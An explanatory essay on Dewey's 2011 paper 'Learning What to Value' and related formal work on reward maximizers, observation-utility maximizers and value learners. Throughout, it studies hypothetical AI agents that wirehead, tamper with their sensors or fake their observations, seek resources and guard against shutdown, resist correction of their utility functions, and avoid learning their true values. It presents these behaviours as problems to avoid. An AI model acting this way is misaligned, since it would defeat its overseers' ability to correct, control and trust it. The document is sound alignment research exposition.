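# Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value": reward maximizers, observation-utility maximizers and value learners

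## The paper and its argument against reward maximizers

*Learning What to Value* (2011) is a six-page paper by Daniel Dewey about what goals people should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. Dewey then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper argues against building such a machine by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to steer a machine's behavior, because a capable enough learner would get more reward by taking control of its rewards than by doing what people want. Dewey proposes two replacements: an agent that judges possible futures by a utility function it already has, and an agent that learns from evidence which utility function is the right one.

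Dewey presented the paper at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, machines with the general abilities of a human mind or better). The conference took place at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. Springer published the paper in the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011). The organisers accepted 28 of the 103 submissions as full papers and 26, including Dewey's, as short papers.

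In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved successor, which could build a better one still, and Good called the runaway result an intelligence explosion. Dewey starts from this prediction without defending it. If it is right, what happens to human values afterwards depends on the goals those machines pursue, so someone has to get the goals right beforehand.

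### Agents, rewards and AIXI

Dewey uses a standard formal model of an agent. Time is divided into numbered cycles, and in cycle k the agent outputs an action, y_k, and then receives an observation, x_k. The agent's life ends after m cycles. The complete record, y_1 x_1 y_2 x_2 … y_m x_m, is called the interaction history, or h. The agent is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action.

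Reinforcement learning adds a number, the reward r_k, to each observation, and the agent's task is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. A reward maximizer chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave the reason for this setup that people will eventually be the agent's environment and want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

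The same work by Marcus Hutter sets out AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, drops those that conflict with what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. No computer can carry this out. Even Hutter's cut-down version, which is measured only against programs of length l and running time t, needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l. Dewey treats AIXI as the limit of what a reward maximizer could do, which lets him reason about very capable ones without knowing how anyone will build them. Whether real trained systems come to resemble that limit is a separate empirical question.

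### A machine inside the world it acts on

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two computing machines that exchange symbols, and neither can access the other's working memory. The environment can give the agent low rewards but cannot damage it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention a common comparison between the agent and a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them.

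A real machine has no such protection. Dewey therefore uses the term "agent implementation" for a physical structure that carries out an agent function as long as nothing around it interferes. Its environment is the real world, which engineers can arrange only in part. A fire, a technician or the machine's own actions can alter the hardware, and its behaviour may then no longer match the function. Dewey concedes that the distinction may not be worth making for narrow programs. It matters for a machine that can model its own circuitry, because such a machine can choose to repair, guard or upgrade that circuitry as it would choose any other action. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had noticed the same gap. In the paper that opens the conference proceedings, they object that the usual theory places agents outside their environment.

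Dewey's rule for a reward maximizer, equation (1) of the paper, reads as follows in slightly simplified notation:

y_k = the action that maximizes Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × P(h | past, y_k)

Here P(h | past, y_k) is the probability of a complete history h, given everything that has happened so far and the action y_k being considered. The bracketed term is the sum of the rewards in h from now until the end. Multiplying the two and summing over every possible future gives the action's expected total reward. The agent calculates this for each available action and takes the one with the highest result.

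Equation (1) departs from AIXI in one detail, which Dewey notes in a footnote and credits to Peter de Blanc. AIXI averages over what the agent might observe and assumes that the agent will again choose the best action at each later decision. An agent implementation cannot count on this, since something may have altered it by then. Equation (1) instead includes the later actions in the history h along with the observations, and P assigns probabilities to both. The agent thus predicts its own future decisions by induction, much as it predicts everything else. If some action would probably lead a technician to scramble the machine's program, equation (1) can account for the bad decisions that would follow, while AIXI assumes that they will not happen.

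Dewey asks only for an "appropriate distribution" over histories, but specifying P is harder than his footnote suggests. Wyeth and Hutter examined a closely related idea, joint AIXI, which puts actions and observations under one universal predictor but still plans by maximizing over its later actions. They proved that for certain problematic action sequences, the predictor fails to learn an environment that only repeats each action back. A standard correction to the predictor fixes this for deterministic environments, and they leave open whether the agent would ever choose the problematic sequences itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats joint AIXI as an inadequate solution and builds a new class of models with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. So equation (1) was still some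 way from a complete specification in 2011. I think this does little to weaken the case against reward maximizers, which needs only an agent that can predict roughly which actions lead to high reward.

### From reward to conflict

Dewey uses the name AI-RL for a hypothetical machine that approximates equation (1). The equation gives AI-RL its final goal, which is to maximize reward. AI-RL can learn instrumental goals from its surroundings, which are things worth doing because they lead to reward, but it does not learn its final goal that way. Equation (1) counts only the rewards in a history, so two futures with equal rewards score the same even if people flourish in one and die out in the other.

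Human goals can therefore matter to AI-RL only as a means to reward, and achieving them does not naturally produce reward. Curing a disease, for example, produces reward only if the designers connect the two. They have to make reward arrive when people get what they want and at no other time. Rewarding good work is the easy part, but the designers must also block every other way of producing reward, whether through the sensor, the cable, the memory chip or the person who presses the button.

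A reward maximizer has reason to take any route to reward that its designers overlook. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gains high reward by taking over the reward signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. Better judgement about when to give reward does not remove the problem. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a later article in The Conversation, restates the worry and predicts that powerful reinforcement learners will turn against human interests even if their operators are neither evil nor foolish.

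A more intelligent AI-RL is better at its assigned work, but also better at finding ways to get reward that its designers missed. Dewey concludes that a reinforcement learner becomes harder to use for human goals as it becomes more intelligent, and that even careful design cannot produce one that works towards those goals without being forced to. An intelligence explosion would worsen the problem by making the machine impossible to contain, but the conflict between its goals and human goals exists without one.

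For an agent that really follows equation (1), the claims about final and instrumental goals are close to true by definition. The claim about intelligence is less certain because it assumes that the agent's abilities will outgrow the barriers. In a newsgroup discussion of the draft, which Tyler (2011) began under the title *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch agreed that reward maximizers would succumb to wireheading if they became too intelligent, but described an arms race in which the countermeasures might keep ahead. Dewey does not estimate how fast either side improves. The premises do establish that people's safety would depend entirely on the barriers, and that the machine would gain by getting past them.

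In an example with invented numbers, a reward-maximizing machine has one decision left and two options. "Work" achieves the human goal with probability 0.8, and gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. "Rewire" gives a reward of 1 for certain but does not achieve the goal. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for working and 1 for rewiring, so the machine rewires.

The 0.8 represents the premise that human goals are only instrumental: achieving the goal adds to the score solely because the designers attached a reward to it. The 1.0 represents a route to reward that the designers failed to block, and the machine is skilled enough to be certain of success. The machine compares only these two numbers, which reflects the premise that reward is its final goal. If the machine were clumsier, so that rewiring succeeded one time in ten and otherwise earned no reward, rewiring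 would be worth 0.1 and the machine would work toward the human goal instead. It would look well behaved to an observer, but its decision rule would be the same, and it would stop working toward the goal once its chance of a successful rewiring passed 0.8.

The machine also has to predict how much reward rewiring would bring before trying it. Hutter describes an environment in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever, with no clue as to which, so no learner can be sure of choosing well. Even an intelligent machine would need evidence about how its reward works to find an unblocked route to rewiring, though a machine that operates in the real world for long would probably come across some.

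### Why seizing the reward would not be the end

Dewey expects a machine in control of its own reward to go on acquiring energy, space, time and freedom from interference, and cites Steve Omohundro's work on self-improving machines for the point. Dewey's other footnote rejects the comparison with a drug user whose stupor makes him harmless. In people, pleasure brings satiation and reduces activity. Equation (1) has no term for satiation, and its sum runs to r_m, the last reward of the agent's life, so the machine still gains from anything that keeps the rewards coming.

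Another invented example shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose the machine has seized control of its reward, collects 1 per cycle, and has 1,000 cycles left, with a 0.1% chance in each cycle that someone shuts it down for good. Its expected total reward is about 632. Cutting the risk to 0.01% per cycle raises the total to about 952, a gain of about 320. With only five cycles left, the same precaution would gain it about 0.01. The danger in the footnote therefore depends heavily on the machine having many cycles left. Hutter says that how far ahead the agent looks is the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI.

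The idea of an agent implementation matters more here than in the argument about seizing the reward. Even AIXI could learn that pressing its own reward button increases its reward, because in Hutter's model the reward comes from the environment. But AIXI cannot represent the possibility of something overwriting its decision rule. An agent that models its own hardware as part of the world can, so it has reason to protect that rule.

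### From the April draft to the conference

A draft was circulating by 25 April 2011, when Tyler posted its abstract. According to the abstract, the paper examines several designs based on AIXI and concludes that the conditions for a successful value learner are "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs. The draft devoted an appendix, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", to the case against reward maximizers. Welch complained that the draft never mentioned reinforcement learning, and that Dewey had overlooked that somebody has to build these machines out of hardware, which is itself part of the environment.

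After the conference accepted the paper, Dewey had to cut four pages. The published version has no appendices. It argues against reinforcement learning in the main text and mentions this argument in the abstract, and it introduces agent implementations on the first page. Dewey had answered Welch's criticisms online in the meantime, but the acknowledgments mention neither Welch nor Tyler.

In a short account written after the conference, Dewey said the main aim had been to get across that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly. Most people seemed to understand this, but almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it. Some told Dewey that they did not care what AGIs did and only wanted to solve the riddle of intelligence. Others asked why one would want to control an AGI instead of letting it do what it wants. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*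 reports a similar mood. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants after the conference. Of more than 200 people registered, 60 replied, and about 85% of those expected AGI to benefit humankind.

In another common reply, this one to the argument itself, some researchers said that their system had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness, instead of one. But if the system adds its signals together, equation (1) still applies to the total, and the machine could seize the source of each signal. A system that combines them by some other rule would not fit the equation as written. Even then, if the rule uses only the signals, a future in which the machine has set them all to their best values will score at least as well as any future in which it did the work.

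## Observation-utility maximizers: judging futures by present values

Dewey's first replacement for a reward maximizer keeps the predictions of equation (1) and changes the score. Instead of adding up the rewards in a possible history, the agent applies a utility function U, which takes a complete interaction history h and returns a number for how good that history is. Dewey builds here on earlier work by Nick Hay. Equation (2) of the paper, in the same simplified notation as before, reads:

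y_k = the action that maximizes Σ U(h) × P(h | past, y_k)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected score. Dewey calls such an agent an observation-utility maximizer, or "O-maximizer" in the April draft. Its designers supply U before it starts, and it gives no special role to any number it receives from outside.

The hard part is designing U. Dewey says what a properly designed U must do but does not write one. Suppose a machine's job is to cure a patient, and U should give 1 to histories in which the patient recovers and 0 to the rest. A history contains only test results, camera images and the machine's own commands, so U has to estimate from these whether the patient recovered. If one of the tests has often been wrong, U must give its results less weight. U must also distinguish outcomes that people value differently, even when the records look alike. For example, a patient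 who has recovered and a patient under heavy sedation may both stop complaining.

### Why the agent would leave its utility function alone

In footnote 3 of the paper, Dewey argues that an observation-utility maximizer, unlike a reward maximizer that seizes its reward, will not rewrite its utility function U, even though a machine that can alter its own hardware could presumably do so. He argues that it will not falsify its memories or tamper with its sensors either.

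The claim about rewriting U follows from equation (2). Suppose the machine could replace U with a function that returns 1 for every history. Afterwards it would have no reason to treat the patient. But it evaluates the replacement with its current U, which gives 0 to a future in which nobody treats the patient. If treatment works with probability 0.8, the machine compares 0.8 for keeping U with 0 for replacing it, and keeps U.

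A plan to create false memories fails for a similar reason. A machine that gives itself a false memory of having cured the patient will later act on that memory and stop the treatment. When it considers the plan, it scores the events it expects, including its own failure to continue the treatment, so the plan gets a low score. This assumes that P accounts for how altered memories affect later actions, which is why Dewey needs to treat the machine as part of the world.

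Curt Welch did not accept the distinction. In the discussion Tyler had started, Welch pointed out that any real machine needs hardware to calculate expected value. He viewed such a machine as two machines, one calculating a value and the other picking actions to maximize the first one's output. The argument against reward maximizers then applies again, he argued, because a sufficiently intelligent agent will always discover that it could modify the calculator.

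Dewey replied online that the agent may well have this option but has no motive to use it. A reward maximizer tries to bring about futures in which it receives high rewards. An observation-utility maximizer tries to bring about futures that score highly under U, not ones in which its hardware will report a high score. The reply is correct for equation (2), where the machine applies its present calculator to imagined futures, so a higher reading from the calculator later on doesn't raise a future's score. Welch's objection does hold for a machine built to maximize the calculator's later output. Such a machine is a reward maximizer with the reward source inside its own case, and the hardware's location doesn't show which of the two rules a machine follows.

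Five years later, a group at the Australian National University proved a version of the claim. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave an agent the power to choose, along with each ordinary action, its own decision rule or utility function for the next step. They compared three ways of valuing the future:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Later actions it expects | Result |
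|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Those of its present rule | Rewrites its utility function to give the maximum everywhere |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Those of its present rule | Indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Those of whatever rule it will have then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present utility function |

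One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command because doing so gives it the highest possible total utility, which is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. A realistic agent does not submit it, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win at chess.

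Equation (2) describes a realistic agent, because the agent scores futures with its present U and uses P to predict its own later actions, including those it would take after an alteration. This makes Peter de Blanc's correction to AIXI more important than its place in a footnote suggests. If Dewey had put U into AIXI's original rule, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best actions, he would have described an ignorant agent that has no reason to protect its own circuitry.

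The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and that modifications do not affect what the environment sends back. Everitt and colleagues cite Dewey only for value learning, and credit equivalent ways of valuing the future to Orseau and Ring and to Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin. They also warn that if the designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses to corrupt the function.

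*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small simulated grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers value each diamond there at +1 and each rock at −1, but the reward function starts with these values swapped. The agent can correct them by visiting a user on the grid. It can also step on two tiles that directly switch the values of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans perfectly sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, while its designers would have given it −1.

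The proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores all future states with the reward function it has now. The paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-rewriting programs and lists Dewey among several people who discussed it later. The remedy comes in two forms. An agent that considers how a changed reward function would affect its later actions avoids both the switches and the user, and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if it will keep pursuing its present goal has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the user's correction and then gathers diamonds.

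Equation (2) corresponds to the rock gatherer. Dewey's agent protects its U whether U is good or bad, so U must be correct from the start. The more compliant design also has a drawback, since it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Both results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, they assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, but an agent might want to change its goals if other people could inspect them and would cooperate more readily after the change.

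### Tampering with the sensors

Sensor readings are harder to deal with because they are part of h, the input to U, so a machine that changes its future readings changes what its present utility function will score. Dewey answers in footnote 3 that tampering leaves evidence in the history, and that a properly designed U will then stop treating the readings as a guide to the real world. The history also includes the machine's own actions, so it contains at least the command that caused the tampering.

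The earlier choice was between working, with a 0.8 chance of success, and rewiring, which we now assume produces a false report of success. If U assigns 0 to a history in which the report came from rewiring, working has the higher expected utility, 0.8 against 0, and the machine works. If U depends only on the final report, rewiring is worth 1, so the machine rewires, as the reward maximizer did.

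Between these cases, suppose that a method of rewiring leaves evidence that U recognizes with probability d. The method then scores 1 − d, and the machine prefers to work only if d is above 0.2. Since the machine chooses the method, it will use the one with the lowest d. Even if U catches a thousand methods, it gives no protection from a machine able to find one that it misses. Footnote 3 avoids this difficulty by assuming a properly designed U, so for sensors it states a requirement on U more than it gives a reason to expect that anyone can meet it.

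Tim Tyler had raised this objection to the draft. Tyler thought counterfeit utility was a more obvious danger than a rewritten utility function, and asked how anyone could tell a machine to maximize temperature itself rather than a proxy or perception of it. Dewey conceded that the draft's account of wireheading was "unconvincing".

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper by Ring and Orseau from the same conference as Dewey's, shows what happens when U fails the requirement. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent also sends the box a short program, which can replace any observation with another. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

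A reinforcement learner programs the box to show it the maximum reward, at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.8, that threshold is about 83%. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is more relevant to Dewey because it is effectively an observation-utility maximizer. It receives no reward signal, and its utility function gives 1 when a goal is achieved and favours achieving it early. This agent also uses the box. If three faked observations would look like success and real success would take ten steps, the threshold under Ring and Orseau's formula is 2^(3−10), or less than 1%.

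The goal-seeker uses the box to fake its observations because its utility depends on observations alone. Its utility function ignores its actions, including sending the program to the box. This does not refute footnote 3, since Dewey's U takes the whole history, but it does show that giving an agent its own goal instead of a reward signal is not enough to prevent self-delusion. Of the four kinds of agent in Ring and Orseau's paper, only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau support most of this with arguments instead of full proofs, and they do not cite Dewey.

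Hibbard proposed a way to build a U that looks past the observations. The idea comes from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), and Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, restates it as a formula. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from experience. It then scores a history h by

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states of the world, P(z | h, q) is how likely the model makes that sequence given the history, and u is the value of those states. For the patient, z would include the course of the illness. A faked test result does not raise the score if the model includes the fact that the machine faked it.

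Such an agent also has a reason to keep its senses working. Suppose the patient's condition switches at random between two states that need different drugs, and the right drug scores 1 and the wrong one 0. A machine with working sensors can score 1 every time, while one that has blinded itself can expect only 0.5. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic world. Once the machine has learned how such a world works, it can calculate the patient's condition without looking.

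The formula also closes a gap in Dewey's account. If U relies on inferences made separately from P, the agent may correctly predict that an action would corrupt its sensors while U still scores the resulting observations as if they were accurate. The agent will then exploit the difference. In Hibbard's design, the predictions and the utility both come from the same model, but the agent can still go wrong if that model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, such as shooting oneself with a pistol mistaken for a hair dryer. I think this comparison understates the danger. A person would make that mistake by accident, but an agent that maximizes U searches for high scores, and some of the highest may come from errors in its model.

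Hibbard's conference paper cites Dewey's argument about reward maximizers and applies the principle of present values to people. The agent should judge futures by what people want now, so that it gains nothing by changing what they want. Everitt and colleagues, in the study with the rocks and diamonds, treat tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems with separate remedies. Scoring the future with the present function solves only the first problem. The proof about realistic agents has the same limit, since it leaves the chess program free to alter the software that displays the board so that every game appears to end in a win.

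### What the form of the agent guarantees

Equation (2) allows reward maximizers. If U(h) is the sum of the rewards in h, equation (2) becomes equation (1), and the agent will seize its reward as before. Any safety must therefore come from the choice of U.

Hibbard argued in 2011 that any O-maximizer can also be translated into a reward maximizer. If every reward before the last is zero, and the last is the expected utility of the outcome given the complete history, an agent that maximizes these rewards will act exactly as the O-maximizer does. Hibbard asked whether the draft's case against reward maximizers then applied to O-maximizers as well. Dewey answered that rewards in this framework are observations, which come from the environment, so one cannot simply define them to equal a mathematical expression.

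Hibbard's construction is sound as a way of ranking histories. To build it, however, an engineer would need a device that calculates the last reward and sends it to the agent, and the agent could then gain by interfering with the device. The equivalence holds only if nobody can tamper with the reward, a condition Dewey expects to fail.

The April draft contains a more general result, that for any computable agent A, some O-maximizer behaves exactly like A. Its utility function U gives 1 to a history if every action in it is the action A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The published paper omits the proof, and Dewey called the construction trivial, since U has to contain a complete copy of A. Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same construction in their work on self-modification.

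Trivial or not, the result means that an observation-utility maximizer can produce any behaviour, given the right utility function. If A is a machine that rewires its sensors and fights off technicians, some U makes an O-maximizer do the same. The draft acknowledged this, and said that O-maximizers as a class therefore lack the kind of characteristic behaviour it had claimed for reward maximizers. Tyler thought that reinforcement learners were just as flexible, because a suitable reward function and enough false memories of training could make one produce any finite sequence of actions that did not destroy it. That weakens any claim that the two classes must behave differently. Dewey's practical point still holds, because Tyler's learner needs designers who control its rewards and memories, and the danger Dewey describes begins when the machine controls the rewards.

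Although equation (2) is simple, its mathematics was still being worked out in December 2025, when Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extended AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Their motive is close to Dewey's, since they argue that AIXI would probably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose. However, they cite Hibbard and Alex Mennen as forerunners, not Dewey.

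Dewey's agent has a fixed lifespan of m cycles. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that may live forever, in which case some utility functions have no best plan. If the agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at time t, waiting one more step is always better, yet waiting forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function U to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the far future can make only a small difference to the utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

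The other difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing observations after a while. One can treat this silence as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If silence means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst reward the environment can give, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. So even with the same rewards and predictions, the best action depends on how silence is interpreted, which equation (2) doesn't specify.

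This mathematics does not supply a U that captures what people want. Hibbard cites a survey of the psychological literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. An observation-utility maximizer needs an accurate description of those values before it starts, and it will resist changes to whatever description it receives.

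## Value learners: uncertainty about which values are right

Dewey's second replacement for a reward maximizer can start work without a finished description of human values. Its designers give it a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is to be right, given the interaction history. Equation (3) of the paper defines this agent, the value learner:

y_k = the action that maximizes Σ P1(h | past, y_k) × [Σ U(h) × P2(U | h)]

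The outer sum runs over possible histories h, and the sum in brackets runs over the candidate utility functions U. P1 makes the same predictions as P in equation (2). P2(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function if the agent's complete history is h. To score a history, the agent weights each candidate's score for it by P2 and adds up the results.

*Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay about Dewey's paper, illustrates the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. One candidate utility function gives a higher score for delivery to home, and the other for delivery to work. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each candidate starts at 50%, a delivery to the right place is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is lowers the total by 0.1. The expected value is 0.5 if the drone guesses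 and 0.9 if it checks first, so it checks. Checking helps because P2 depends on the complete history, including what the drone learns on the way. If the drone scored every future with its present 50-50 mixture, either destination would be worth 0.5 whatever it found out, and checking would only subtract 0.1.

P2 also determines what counts as evidence about values. Dewey hopes that such evidence need not become a goal, the way reward does for a reward maximizer. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about values, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter objected that the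 machine cannot tell whether an action is friendly or is merely called friendly, and might torture the owner into repeating the word. Equation (3) allows either outcome. The value learner ignores forced praise only if P2 doesn't treat it as evidence about values.

### Why a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer

The sum in brackets depends on nothing but h. Each U(h) is a number fixed by the history, and so is each P2(U | h). The whole sum is therefore a single function of the history:

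V(h) = Σ U(h) × P2(U | h)

Putting V into equation (3) gives equation (2) with V in place of U, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer whose utility function has an inner structure, as *Value learners & wireheading* also points out. The agent will protect P2 for the same reason that Dewey's first agent protects U, so a mistake in P2 is as lasting as one in U.

Designers may find it easier to write down what counts as evidence about human values than to write down the values themselves. But P2 has to assign probabilities to utility functions for every possible history, including those in which the agent has bribed, drugged or deceived the people it learns from, and the agent's safety depends on the probabilities assigned in those cases.

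Bostrom's book adapts equation (3) to score possible worlds instead of histories. In this version, as Petersen (2020) describes it in *Machines learning values*, a fixed "value criterion" determines which candidate is right. One of Bostrom's examples is an instruction to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can revise its beliefs about what the envelope contains, but Bostrom accepts that "learning does not change the goal". In Dewey's notation, this lasting goal is V.

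The term "value learning" soon covered more than equation (3). Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, uses it for the general question of how a machine could learn what to value, including from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. Soares describes a system that rates outcomes by its current standards and may remove its own learning mechanism if it predicts that more labelled data will lower the ratings of the outcomes it now prefers. Equation (3) avoids this fault because it scores each future with the probabilities that hold at the end of that future.

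A real machine could only approximate the equation, and approximation may reintroduce the fault. Suppose a machine can look only N steps ahead. At its next step, it will look one step further into the future than it does now, but it currently gives that extra step no value. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that the machine would therefore have an incentive to change itself to look N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2, and so on.

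### Testing footnote 4

Dewey says in footnote 4 that an agent cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of any utility function through its actions, as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability. This answers the worry that a machine that learns its values from experience might arrange that experience so that it comes to believe in a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

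For an action y, the probability that the agent can expect to give U in the end is

Σ P1(h | past, y) × P2(U | h)

Footnote 4 is true if this sum is the same for every action. If P1 and P2 both come from one joint distribution over histories and utility functions, the sum is P(U | past, y), the probability of U given the past and the action y. If U is also independent of the action in that distribution, the sum reduces to P(U | past), which is the same for every action.

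This argument depends on U being independent of the action. Multiplying any P1 by any P2 gives a joint distribution, so the laws of probability alone do not rule out one in which the action affects U. Dewey's paper does not require independence, so a designer can follow equation (3) exactly and still build an agent that violates the footnote.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an example called "Cake or Death", named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns 50% probability to a utility function that counts cakes and 50% to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it may first ask which function is right. If it can't predict the answer, asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Killing three people without asking has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

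Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will become certain of cake, bake one, and score 1. If it does not ask, it will stay at 50-50, kill three people, and score 1.5. The second score is higher, so it does not ask. The probabilities add up to 1 in both futures, but the agent's choice determines whether it ends up assigning cake a probability of 100% or 50%.

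The agent can also have an incentive to seek an answer it already expects. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing that answer would be worth 3 and hearing nothing would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong turns the claim in footnote 4 into a condition that designers have to meet, conservation of expected ethics. The probability the agent expects to give any utility function U after any action a must equal the probability it gives U now. The agent can still change its mind by learning. Asking may move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, provided the agent thinks both results equally likely, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1, so killing three people is worth 0 to it whether or not it asks.

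This condition is not strong enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the things are cake and death, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. Without advice on values, it will make three of the easy thing and expect to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard thing is the right value, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it would rather not hear the advice. But cake and death are equally likely to be the hard thing, so the advice leaves the probability of cake at 0.5. The agent can therefore satisfy the condition and still avoid learning which value is right.

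Armstrong's repair is to require the same equality given any fact f:

expected P(U | f) after action a = P(U | f) now

Suppose f is "death is easy". If an agent would learn by asking that the hard option is right, it must already assign probability 0 to death being right when death is easy, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition for every fact, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

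The paper's fallback is an agent that switches from one utility function to another when it receives a signal. It also receives a compensating constant, so that it neither seeks nor resists the switch. However, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain according to its present values.

Armstrong says in a footnote that Dewey mixes two formulas, one in which the right values depend on the world and another in which they depend on the agent's evidence and planned action. The second formula causes a cruder failure, in which the agent avoids asking even when it does not know the answer, because it judges its later choices by its present values. Equation (3) avoids this failure because "cake" and "death" are different observations and lead to different histories.

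The footnote is right about a narrower point. Suppose the drone hands the sandwich to a colleague who always takes it to the customer, and the drone never finds out where the customer was. The delivery is certain to succeed, so it should score 1. But given the drone's history, each place still has a 50% probability, so each candidate scores the history 0.5, and equation (3) returns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The equation averages the scores and the probabilities separately, so it doesn't account for the sandwich always going where the customer is.

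### Learning values from a reward signal

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the case where the evidence about values is a reward. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A person with the true utility function u* looks at the state and sends the reward u*(s). The agent's sensor may distort this reward, so the reward r that the agent observes may differ from u*(s).

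The agent uses one set of beliefs, B, to predict which state an action leads to and which reward it will observe there. It uses another, C, to assign a probability to each candidate utility function, and it updates C as if every observed reward were genuine. After observing r in state s, it keeps only the candidates with u(s) = r, so the weighted average of their utilities for s is also r. The value of an action is therefore the expected observed reward, which makes the value learner a reward maximizer.

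In a chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a false one, which scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and rewire its sensor to report 1. That report rules out the true function, so the agent's updated values score the loss at 1, and it prefers to lose.

Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, B and C give each possible reward the same probability. With the rewired sensor, B is certain of a reward of 1 after a loss, while C gives it only 1/3, so the agent may not rewire. They prove that for any permitted action the value becomes

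V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

Here C(u) is the agent's belief before it sees the reward. The proof shows that every permitted action satisfies a version of conservation of expected ethics. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the 0 for a neutral position. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives, just as someone should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

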